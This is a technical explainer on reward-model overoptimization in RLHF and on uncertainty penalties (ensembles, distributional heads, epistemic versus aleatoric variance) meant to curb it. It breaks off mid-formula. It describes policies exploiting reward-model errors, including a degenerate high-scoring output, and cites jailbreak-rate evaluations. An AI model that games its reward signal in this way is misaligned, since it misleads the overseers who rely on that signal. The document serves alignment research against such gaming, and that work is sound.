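# Cheap uncertainty estimates for reward models as a penalty against reward exploitation

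## Why a reward model's errors get exploited, and the idea of an uncertainty penalty

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score that estimates how much a person would like the response. Developers use these scores to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or to pick the best of several drafts, because human judges can't rate every output. The reward model is fitted to limited data, so it scores some responses too high, and training that rewards high scores pushes a language model towards those responses. One remedy is to subtract an estimate of each score's uncertainty from the score.

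The policy, π, is the language model being optimized. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a pretrained model that has already been trained on example answers. The proxy reward r̂(x,y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the gold reward r*(x,y) is the measure a given experiment uses to represent true quality.

### From comparisons to a score

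Reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator sees two responses to a prompt x and marks one of them, y⁺, as better than the other, y⁻. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into the probability of that judgement:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻ | x) = σ( r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 percent. Training minimizes the average of −log σ( r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻) ) over the comparisons. The network is normally a pretrained language model in which a linear layer replaces the word-predicting output layer. The score is then r̂(x,y) = φᵀe(x,y), where e(x,y) is the embedding (the model's internal vector for the prompt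 and response at the last layer) and φ is a vector of learned weights.

This likelihood depends only on differences between scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding any constant C(x) to every score for a prompt therefore changes nothing. Two reward models fitted to the same data can thus have scores at different levels, and comparing their raw scores may be meaningless. To fix this, they add a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. The likelihood also does not represent uncertainty. A model can give the same score of 2 to a response like thousands in the training data and to one unlike any of them. For this reason, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that scalar models trained this way provide no uncertainty estimate.

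### Two ways to optimize against the score

In RLHF the policy's weights change so as to solve

max over π of E[ r̂(x,y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π

The KL divergence measures, in nats, how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from the reference, and the KL coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which takes many small steps. In the exact solution, π(y|x) is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r̂(x,y)/β ), so overestimating a response's reward by ε multiplies its probability, relative to correctly scored responses, by e^(ε/β). With β = 0.1, an overestimate of half a point makes a response about 148 times as likely, relative to those responses, as it should be.

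Best-of-N leaves the weights alone. It draws N responses y₁, …, y_N from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward:

y_best = the y_i that maximizes r̂(x, y_i)

The divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference policy is usually taken to be log N − (N−1)/N. This is 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 8.4 for N = 12,500, so each further nat takes nearly three times as many samples. The formula gives only an upper bound, though early studies treated it as exact. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) notes this, citing later work by Beirami and colleagues.

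### Selection favours overestimates

Suppose the reference policy can produce five responses to some prompt, and suppose their true values are known.

| Response | Gold reward | Error of the score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.2 | 1.7 |
| C | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | +1.9 | 2.4 |
| E | 0.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The errors average zero, so the reward model is unbiased over the five responses. But D gets the highest score, even though its true value is half the average. The errors on A and E do little harm because underestimating a response only keeps it from being selected, whereas an overestimated response can be selected as the output.

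Selecting from more drafts makes this worse. As N goes from one to five, the winner's proxy reward, averaged over every way of drawing N of the five drafts, rises from 1.00 to 1.86, 2.10, 2.26 and 2.40. Its average gold reward rises from 1.00 to 1.15 at N = 2, then falls to 0.95, 0.70 and 0.50. Choosing between two drafts helps because most of the scores are roughly right, but larger draws are more likely to include the one bad score. Overoptimization is this pattern of the proxy reward continuing to rise while the gold reward falls.

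Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the gentlest version of the problem. Let the proxy be the gold reward plus independent noise Z with mean zero, both normally distributed, and let μ be the average gold reward. Then

E[ r* | r̂ ] = μ + (r̂ − μ) · Var(r*) / ( Var(r*) + Var(Z) )

If noise and true quality have equal variance, half of any lead in proxy reward reflects true quality and the other half is noise. In this model, though, gold reward keeps rising with proxy reward, only more slowly. An actual decline needs another cause, and Gao and colleagues mainly attribute it to responses outside the range of the training data. In their example, longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. Optimization then drives the policy to lengths where the rule no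 longer holds.

An uncertainty penalty can improve the choice of response only if some responses have noisier scores than others. If the noise has equal variance everywhere, the formula shrinks all scores by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged.

Exploiting a reward model's errors can badly degrade a policy's answers. In one run by Yang and colleagues, the policy was asked to name a company that gives back to the community. After long training, it answered with a loop of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy reward was 7.1 and the gold reward was −0.9.

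### The gold-proxy experiment

Tracing both curves with human judges would take a huge number of labels, because the gold reward has to be measured at many points during optimization. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold model, in place of human judges. They generated pairs of responses with the policy and marked the one the gold model scored higher. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using PPO or best-of-N, and plotted the proxy and gold scores against the square root of the KL divergence.

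The gold reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL and two fitted constants a and b, the curves followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting height at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to N = 1,000, then checked it at N = 60,000, so the check tested a prediction beyond the original data. The constant b, which controls the decline, shrank smoothly as the proxy reward models grew. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same change in reward, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

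In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL coefficient β did not raise the gold reward reached at a given divergence from the reference policy. It acted much like stopping the training early, though they warn that this could depend on their hyperparameters. There is still reason to expect a limit to how well the KL term can prevent exploitation, because it penalizes distance from the reference policy whether or not the reward model is reliable at that distance. Eisenstein and colleagues argue that the policy should move away from the reference where the gain in reward is certain.

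Gao and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this design. The gold model is itself a neural network and may make some of the same errors as the proxies, and the experiment leaves out the gap between the labels annotators give and what people want. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, flipped a quarter of the labels to reflect disagreement among human annotators, who typically agree only 60 to 75 percent of the time. They also switched to open models, with 7 billion parameters in the gold model, 1.4 billion in the policy, and 7 million to 1.3 billion in the proxies. Yang and colleagues used much the same setup.

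Those are small models by today's standards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, up to 300,000 comparisons and N up to 8,192. They found that the highest gold reward best-of-N can reach grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, this fit (R² = 0.992) was far better than growth in proportion to √M (0.803) or M (0.571), but hardly distinguishable from log M (0.990). They also derive the law from an idealized model in which the gain over the reference policy, for a KL budget K, is at most of order √(min{log M, K}). Once K exceeds log M, a larger KL budget no longer raises this bound. They tested the law only on best-of-N sampling, not on a policy trained by reinforcement learning. If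 it holds more widely, collecting more labels would help only slowly, since √(log M) grows by only about 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

### Subtracting the uncertainty

Offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record and cannot test its guesses, has long faced the same difficulty, and a common answer there is to value uncertain options conservatively. Carried over to reward models, this gives the penalized reward

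r̂(x,y) − λ · u(x,y)

Here u(x,y) is the uncertainty estimate, intended to measure how far the proxy may be from the gold reward, and the penalty coefficient λ sets its weight. The penalized reward replaces r̂ in either objective. If λu is large enough that the true reward is probably above the penalized reward, the penalized reward is a lower confidence bound.

Suppose u is 1.5 for D and 0.3 for the other four responses in the earlier example. With λ = 1, D's score drops to 0.9 and B wins with 1.4, so the gold reward of the chosen response rises from 0.5 to 1.5. With λ = 0.5, D still beats B, by 1.65 to 1.55, so the penalty doesn't change the choice. It also doesn't change the choice at any λ if u is 0.3 for all five. A, the best response, loses in every case because its score is too low and the penalty can't raise it. The penalty therefore helps only if u is larger where the score is too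 high, which presumably requires u to reflect what the reward model has not learned rather than how much annotators disagree.

### Ensembles, and what they cost

The first estimates of u for this purpose came from training an ensemble of reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds, which changed the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. Their penalized reward is the mean of the five scores minus λ times their variance. Others subtract the standard deviation instead, or use the lowest score as the reward.

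Disagreement between reward models can be informative because the comparisons they are trained on leave much undetermined. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, and within each group, held-out accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on summaries and on assistant dialogues, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. An ensemble cannot reveal an error that all its members share. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, the variance penalty removed the decline in gold reward under best-of-N, and it did the same under PPO when combined with a small KL term. These results made people want a less expensive way to get the same benefit.

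Coste and colleagues call their ensemble relatively inexpensive, and it is compared with pretraining a larger reward model, particularly when most of the proxies have 44 million parameters. Ensembles of ordinary-sized reward models need more compute and memory. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) count k training runs and k full sets of parameters to hold in memory. They used three models built on a 7-billion-parameter network, whose weights alone take about 42 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and they could not run PPO with them. Ensembles whose members differ in pretraining are more diverse, but they need k pretraining runs as well.

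An ensemble also adds computation throughout optimization, since every member has to score every response. In the best-of-N experiments of Coste and colleagues, with 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, generating the responses and scoring them with the proxy and gold models took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time. Five members still give only a rough estimate of the variance. Hahami and colleagues put the relative error of a variance computed from k members at √(2/(k−1)), which is 71 percent for k = 5. By the same formula, an error of 10 percent would require 201 members. This imprecision did not visibly reduce the final gold rewards in the study by Coste and colleagues, where four members did about as well as five.

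Ensemble members can share parts to reduce memory and computation. They can share a single network and differ only in their output layers, but Zhang, Chen and colleagues expected this to limit the members' diversity. They preferred to give each member a low-rank adapter (LoRA) too, a small trainable product of two thin matrices added to a frozen weight matrix. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports the savings outside reward modelling. With 16 members, adapters needed about 14 times fewer parameters and 9 times less memory at inference than full copies, and ran more than five times faster, though training took about as long. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), Zhang, Ton and colleagues object that PPO must still query each adapter for every sample. They add that the memory an ensemble of full models occupies limits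 the size of the reward model, and larger reward models are generally better.

Four families of methods try to get u from a single reward model instead. Distributional heads change the output layer so that the model predicts a spread, or a whole distribution, along with the score. Final-layer formulas leave the trained model unchanged and use its embeddings of the training data to compute how poorly that data determines the score of a new response. Zhang, Ton and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of d² operations per score for an embedding of d numbers. Bayesian low-rank adapters, which Yang and colleagues brought to reward models, put a probability distribution over the adapter's weights and compute the resulting spread of scores. Distance and outlier scores measure how far a response's embedding lies from those of familiar responses and use that distance directly as u.

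## Which kind of uncertainty a penalty should measure

Some methods that get u from a single reward model estimate how little the training data reveals about a score, and others estimate how much raters disagree about the response. One can be high when the other is low, and a penalty on disagreement pushes the policy towards different answers than a penalty on missing knowledge does.

### Three sources of doubt about a score

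Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the reward function that more preference data would reduce. A reward model trained on recipes and emails has high epistemic uncertainty when it scores a legal contract. Aleatoric uncertainty is the spread in the preference labels. If half of raters like a sarcastic reply and half dislike it, collecting more labels doesn't make the next one easier to predict. Misspecification error is error that persists even with unlimited data of the same kind, because the data or the model class is systematically wrong. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better, and more comparisons won by longer answers only strengthen that rule.

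Whether a reward score can have aleatoric uncertainty depends on the statistical model. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each response has one fixed reward, and randomness enters only when a rater turns a difference in reward into a choice. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, makes this assumption, so its scores have only epistemic uncertainty. Other work lets the reward itself vary, giving each response a normal distribution with its own spread. Wider spreads move the predicted preference closer to 50 percent.

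### Splitting the variance

Let Y be 1 if a rater prefers a response to some fixed comparison response, and 0 otherwise. Let θ stand for the reward model's parameters, which the training data does not pin down exactly. The law of total variance is

Var(Y) = Var_θ( E[Y | θ] ) + E_θ( Var[Y | θ] )

The first term, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much the predicted preference varies across the parameter settings θ that are plausible given the data. The second, aleatoric uncertainty, is the label noise that would remain if θ were known, averaged over those settings. If p_θ is the predicted probability that Y = 1, the two terms are Var(p_θ) and the average of p_θ(1 − p_θ).

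Two responses can have the same predicted 50 percent chance of beating the comparison response for different reasons. Suppose four thousand raters have judged the first one and split evenly, so the data determines its probability of winning to within about 0.8 percentage points. The second is unlike anything in the training data, and half of the plausible parameter settings give it a 95 percent chance while the other half give it 5 percent.

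| | Divisive response | Unfamiliar response |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic variance | 0.0001 | 0.2025 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.2499 | 0.0475 |
| Total variance | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Standard deviation of the score's lead over the comparison response | 0.03 | 2.94 |

The two responses have the same total variance, because any yes-or-no label with a predicted probability of one half has a variance of 0.25. A penalty based on the total would therefore treat them alike. But their uncertainties on the reward score's scale differ by a factor of nearly a hundred. The divisive response's score is almost certainly level with the comparison response's, while the unfamiliar response's score may be about three points above or below it.

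Neither the aleatoric nor the epistemic term includes misspecification error. Both are computed over parameter settings of the assumed model, and the data may single out one setting even if none is right. In *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) point out that the usual guarantee that Bayesian methods converge on the truth as data accumulates holds only if the model class contains the truth. Otherwise, they say, it is unclear what the two terms mean. A reward model can therefore have low epistemic variance and still be confidently wrong about features that appear often in its training data.

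### The argument for penalizing only epistemic uncertainty

Exploitation requires overestimated rewards. If r̂ equalled each response's mean value to raters, selecting for high scores would find the responses that raters like most on average. So the penalty should target error in the estimated mean.

An estimated mean score can be accurate even when the labels are noisy. The divisive response in the table has nearly the largest possible label noise, yet its score is accurate to within 0.03. Noise does slow learning, because a mean estimated from n noisy labels has a variance of about the noise variance divided by n. But the epistemic term already includes this effect, which shrinks as labels accumulate.

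If both premises hold, a penalty on disagreement corrects no error and can teach the policy to prefer worse answers. Suppose a blunt critique of a manuscript is worth 2.0 to the average rater, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between raters, and a bland compliment is worth 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. With λ = 1, the critique's penalized reward is 0.5 and the compliment's is 0.8. The policy learns to give compliments, even though both means were correct and the critique's was twice as high. Across many prompts, such a penalty would favour inoffensive answers.

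Hahami and colleagues similarly conclude from the theory of pessimistic rewards that a variance penalty is useful only if the variance tracks epistemic uncertainty.

### Disagreement can make the mean wrong

The weak point is the premise about label noise, which treats disagreement between annotators as random error around a shared opinion. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), such disagreement often reflects differences in individual perspective rather than simple noise.

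In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study how "hidden context" affects a fitted reward model. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or instructions. They prove that with unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability of being preferred to another response. This ranking matches the ranking by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. The two rankings can differ if some responses divide raters more than others.

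Their synthetic experiment illustrates this with alternatives that are numbers a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values a at exactly a. From 0.8 up, half of the raters value it at 2a and half at zero, so the average value is still a. An alternative at 0.9 is better on average than one at 0.7, but its Borda count is only 0.5, because half of the raters put it at the bottom, while the count at 0.7 is 0.8. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and so ranked 0.7 above 0.9. No amount of further data of this kind would correct the order, so the error comes from misspecification, and the epistemic term would shrink to zero while the error remained.

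A disagreement penalty can change a choice only if raters are more divided over some responses than others. The guarantee for the mean no longer applies in those cases, which undermines the premise.

A penalty does not necessarily correct the mean. In the synthetic experiment, the divisive alternatives already score too low, and a penalty would lower them further. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that comparisons cannot in general reveal the direction of the error. Suppose one response is worth 0 to everybody, and a second is worth 3 to half of the raters and −1 to the rest, so the second is better on average. If the second response's values were 1 and −3 instead, it would be worse on average, but raters would still split evenly and the labels would be identical. A penalty on disagreement avoids the bad version of the second response but also gives up the good one. Whether that is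 sensible depends on how much worse it is to harm some users than to forgo a benefit to others.

### Distributional Preference Learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues make that trade deliberately, for safety. Their method, distributional preference learning, trains a reward model to output a distribution of values for each response, intended to represent how the value varies with the hidden context. One version outputs the mean μ and standard deviation s of a normal distribution. For a comparison in which response a beat response b, its loss is

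−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version outputs probabilities for ten evenly spaced values, and its loss is minus the log of the probability that a value drawn for a exceeds one drawn for b, with ties counting half. Neither version is meant to capture uncertainty due to limited data, and the authors say so explicitly. Even with infinite data the distributions would not narrow to a point.

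They tested it on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The reward model isn't told which standard a rater used, so the standard is hidden context. But in the original data, a model could predict the standard from the prompt, because the harmlessness prompts were mostly chosen to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. When GPT-3.5 used the same standard as the original rater, it agreed with that rater 63 percent of the time.

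They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B as the reward model and had it score 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful response scored higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary test comparisons in which the model agreed with the raters about which response was more helpful. For risk-averse scoring, they replaced the mean with the 0.01 quantile, the value that a response's score has only a 1 percent chance of falling below. For a normal distribution this equals μ − 2.33s, the penalized reward with λ = 2.33 and rater disagreement as u.

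| Reward model and labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, both, risk-averse | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, both, risk-averse | 13.4% | 66.2% |

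Risk aversion cut the jailbreak rate for both versions and lowered helpfulness accuracy by at most two points. The distributions also reflected the conflict between the two standards. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between the means accounted for 89 percent of the total variance in value with helpfulness labels alone and 77 percent with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53 percent with both.

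This is modest evidence for penalizing disagreement in general. The risk-averse mean-and-variance model scored the harmful response higher in nine fewer of the 187 pairs than the ordinary model did. The researchers scored fixed responses and did not train a policy against the penalized reward. They also set up the conflict so that the divisive response was the harmful one, which is the case where risk aversion helps.

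### Whom risk aversion protects

Their other example shows why that matters. A company trains a chatbot for college applicants on feedback from its customers, who are mostly well off. Most of these customers prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to omit the grant, which seriously harms the students who need it.

Suppose 20 percent of users are low-income and gain 10 points from an answer that mentions the grant, while the other 80 percent lose 1 point. Mentioning it is better by 1.2 points on average, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the votes scores it 1.4 points lower. Whether a disagreement penalty helps depends on which answer counts as 0 for everyone. If omitting the grant counts as 0, mentioning it is worth 10 to low-income users and −1 to the rest, so the penalty falls on mentioning it and harms the minority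 further. If mentioning it counts as 0, omitting it is worth −10 to low-income users and 1 to the rest, so the penalty falls on omitting it. The second description is the natural one, since a poor student who never hears of the grant is badly off. But comparisons between these two answers can't distinguish the descriptions, because the differences in value are the same in both.

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on datasets with several raters per comparison. In a best-of-N test on 500 prompts, scoring responses by lower quantiles of the predicted distribution gave higher average gold rewards. This counts against the view that a disagreement penalty corrects no error. Their gold model gives each response a single score and does not represent minority views, so the gain presumably came from avoiding overestimates.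 Perhaps raters tend to disagree about responses that are also hard to score. Outside language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) applies the same idea in Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, by reducing rewards according to the variance of hand-crafted annotations.

The argument for an epistemic penalty applies more generally, because overestimates are bad whatever the designer wants to maximize. A penalty on rater disagreement partly changes the goal, from responses that raters value highly on average towards responses that few raters would consider very bad. A designer may want both penalties, with a separate λ for each, but this requires estimating the two kinds of uncertainty separately.

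### The uncertainty of a single score depends on a convention

Pairwise labels determine only the differences between scores for the same prompt, not their overall level, so the uncertainty of a single score is partly arbitrary. Suppose three ensemble members score two responses at 1 and 0, at 4 and 3, and at 7 and 6. The standard deviation of the first response's score is 3, even though all three members give the same one-point difference, which is all the labels can determine.

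Such an offset can undo a penalty. In the earlier example with five responses, a penalty with λ = 1 ranked B (score 1.7, u = 0.3) above the overrated D (score 2.4, u = 1.5). If the members' overall levels also vary, independently of everything else, with a standard deviation of 3, the variances add and u becomes 3.35 for D and 3.01 for B. The penalized rewards are then −0.95 for D and −1.31 for B, so D is ranked above B again. If the penalty uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, the offset adds 9 to both penalties and doesn't change the ranking.

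Pulling the scores towards zero during training, as Eisenstein and colleagues do, removes most of the offset. *RewardUQ* describes this step as crucial and often overlooked. Another option is to measure the uncertainty of the difference between a response's score and that of a fixed comparison response, which cancels the offset exactly. But the comparison response then has zero uncertainty, however unfamiliar it is, and the values of u depend on which comparison response is used.

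Fang and colleagues prove that when a reward model predicts both a mean μ and a standard deviation s, multiplying every μ and s by the same positive number leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. A predicted standard deviation of 2 therefore means nothing on its own. This rescaling doesn't change the ranking by μ − λs, because the whole expression is multiplied by the same number, but it can change the ranking by μ − λs². In reinforcement learning, it also changes the weight of the reward relative to the KL term.

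Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels for individual responses, stating whether the quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of exceeding them, and z₁ and z₂ are the matching points on the standard normal curve (z = Φ⁻¹(q)), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s·z₁

With thresholds at −1 and 1, a response that exceeds the lower threshold 84 percent of the time and the upper one 50 percent of the time has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so its spread s is 2 and its mean μ is 1. In the experiments, the predicted mean and spread were strongly correlated, and the correlation weakened when these labels were added. The labels were produced by thresholding scores from another reward model or an AI judge. One such score per response contains no information about disagreement between people, so the resulting scale probably does not match the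 scale of human disagreement.

### Binary labels discard how strongly raters agreed

Most preference data records only which response won. Hahami and colleagues note that a response preferred by 51 percent of raters then gets the same label as one preferred by 99 percent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first share corresponds to a lead of 0.04 points and the second to 4.6. Where several people have judged each pair, training can use the share of votes as a soft label. Fang and colleagues found that this shrinks the leads on contested pairs. *Diverging Preferences* recommends roughly the same outcome, with a tie or a small advantage when raters are divided. Disagreement then affects the score directly, without a penalty, but the model still can't distinguish a contested pair from a pair of equally good responses.

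With one label per pair, it can be impossible to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Ahdritz and colleagues explain why using X-rays that may or may not show a fracture needing a cast, and the same reasoning applies to preferences. Suppose a reward model cannot distinguish between the pairs in a large group, and gives the first response in each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. Raters might be evenly split on every pair, or they might be unanimous on every pair but favor the first response in only half of them. In either case, about half of the single labels would favor the first response.

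A second independent label for each pair distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty. Two raters disagree half the time if opinion is evenly split and never if it is unanimous. The expected rate of disagreement is twice the average of p(1 − p), the aleatoric term in the variance formula. If the model's probabilities are right, the rate would be about 50 percent for pairs like the divisive response in the table and 9.5 percent for pairs like the unfamiliar one. Ahdritz and colleagues build on this to give guarantees for both terms, but the guarantees hold only on average over inputs like those in the labelled data. A policy under optimization moves away from such inputs, so even two labels for every pair would not guarantee a correct split on the responses it ends up producing.

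## Reward models that predict their own spread

The distributional preference learning of Siththaranjan and colleagues is one way to make a reward model output a distribution instead of a single number. Later designs use other kinds of labels and other ways of turning the distribution into an uncertainty estimate. Predicting the spread takes almost no extra compute. But the model learns the spread from the labels, so it mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and nothing in the training makes it reliable on unfamiliar responses.

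### Two outputs instead of one

A mean-and-variance head adds a second vector of weights to the one that produces the score. Its two outputs are the mean μ of a normal distribution of rewards and log s, the logarithm of that distribution's standard deviation. The head outputs the logarithm because exponentiating it always gives a positive standard deviation.

To train such a head on comparisons, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, average the Bradley-Terry formula over both rewards. Let responses 1 and 2 have independent rewards r₁ and r₂. Only the difference z = r₁ − r₂ affects the preference, and the difference of two independent normal variables is also normal, so

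z ~ N( μ₁ − μ₂, s₁² + s₂² ) and P(1 preferred to 2) = E[ σ(z) ]

This average has no simple formula, so they estimate it from random draws. Each draw is z = (μ₁ − μ₂) + √(s₁² + s₂²)·ε, where ε is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Writing the draw this way lets the gradient reach the means and the spreads. The loss is the negative log of the winner's estimated probability. If the response with the higher drawn reward always won, the loss would be the one Siththaranjan and colleagues used.

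### Why a misjudged pair raises the variance

When raters prefer response 1 in a pair, one model's mean scores might put it two points behind response 2, while another's put it two points ahead. The combined standard deviation is √(s₁² + s₂²).

| Combined standard deviation | Winner's probability, 2 points behind | Loss | Winner's probability, 2 points ahead | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.13 | 88% | 0.13 |
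| 2 | 22% | 1.49 | 78% | 0.25 |
| 4 | 32% | 1.13 | 68% | 0.39 |

A wider spread moves the prediction towards 50 percent, which reduces the loss when the model ranks the pair wrongly and increases it when the ranking is right. Sun and colleagues explain this by the shape of the logistic curve, which bends upwards below zero and downwards above it. They conclude that training will make the model less confident where it is wrong and more confident where it is right.

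Correcting the means would also reduce the loss on the misjudged pair, but by less when the spread is wide. As the gap closes, the loss falls at a rate of 0.88 per point if the combined standard deviation is zero, but only 0.50 if it is 2. The spread also rises for both responses, even if only one of the two scores was wrong.

A single training pair can't justify a lasting increase in the predicted spread, because the network has to give similar pairs similar spreads. For pairs with a two-point gap, a spread of 2 gives a lower average loss than no spread once the model misjudges more than about 17 percent of them. Those errors may come from disagreement among raters or from a reward model that has learned the wrong rule. The spread can therefore reflect some misspecification error as well as aleatoric uncertainty, as long as the error shows up in the training labels.

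Comparisons are a weak source of information about spread, though. A lead of 2 with a spread of 2 predicts the same 78 percent as a lead of 1.24 with no spread. Separating the two requires comparing the same response with several opponents. If it beats weak opponents only slightly more often than strong ones, a wide spread fits better than any single score. Most responses in a preference dataset have only one or a few opponents, so the evidence has to come from other responses with similar embeddings. And if a large network ranks every training pair correctly, each pair pushes the spread down, including pairs on which raters were divided.

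### Learning the spread from ratings

Ratings give more direct evidence. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, start from an 8-billion-parameter reward model and train it on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates responses on attributes such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. The head of their Uncertainty-aware Reward Model (URM) outputs a mean μ_i and a standard deviation s_i for each attribute i. It treats the attributes as independent. If R_i is the rating, the loss, apart from a constant, is

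Σ_i [ log s_i + (R_i − μ_i)² / (2s_i²) ]

The first term keeps the spread from growing without limit, and the second penalizes errors more heavily when the predicted spread is small. If the rating is 4 and the predicted mean is 2, the loss is 7.31 with s = 0.5 and 1.19 with s = 2. The loss is lowest when s matches the typical size of the error on responses that the model can't tell apart. As with comparisons, this error includes both the noise in the ratings and the mean's own errors on the training data. Unlike comparisons, ratings have a fixed scale, so the level and size of the outputs are not arbitrary.

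The reward is a weighted sum of the attribute scores, with weights that are either fixed or produced by a small additional network. Lou and colleagues estimate uncertainty by adding up the attributes' variances. Their description suggests that this sum is unweighted. If so, disagreement about an attribute that barely affects the reward can still produce a large u.

Lou and colleagues also tried a simpler loss, the squared distance between the rating R and a score drawn from the model's own distribution. Averaged over draws, this loss is (μ − R)² + s², so it pushes the spread s towards zero on every training example, whatever the label. In practice s fell to around 0.01. They suggest that the remaining spread indicates how familiar the model is with the input, but since the loss favours zero spread on every example, what remains mostly shows how far training had got.

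This loss nevertheless produced the more accurate reward models. On RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, models trained with it scored 92.9 from one starting model and 89.9 from another. Models trained with the likelihood loss scored 91.7 and 87.6, slightly below otherwise identical models that predict no spread (92.0 and 88.3). Lou and colleagues use the likelihood version wherever they need the uncertainty. Sun and colleagues found no such drop in accuracy when training on comparisons. Their model scored 84.2, against 82.9 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 84.8 for the average of five.

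The ensemble version, URME, trains three URMs with different random seeds, heads and orderings of the data. It offers two uncertainty estimates. One is the largest difference between any two members' rewards, and this is what Lou and colleagues use for epistemic uncertainty. The other takes the size of each member's predicted covariance and keeps the largest:

u(x,y) = max over members j of √( Σ_i s_ij⁴ )

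They follow earlier work in offline reinforcement learning in treating this as a measure of both kinds of uncertainty. But it doesn't compare the members' means, so if all three predict a small spread for a response, it stays small however much their scores differ. The gap between rewards does reflect those differences, but it requires several full 8-billion-parameter networks, which using a single model was meant to avoid.

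### Turning overlap into an uncertainty score

Sun and colleagues train their Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model (PURM) with the comparison loss above, but they don't use s itself as the uncertainty estimate. They argue that a wide distribution can still be certain if it lies far from the others, because its rank is then clear. So they measure how much two reward distributions overlap, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

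BC = √( 2s₁s₂ / (s₁² + s₂²) ) · exp( −(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(s₁² + s₂²)) )

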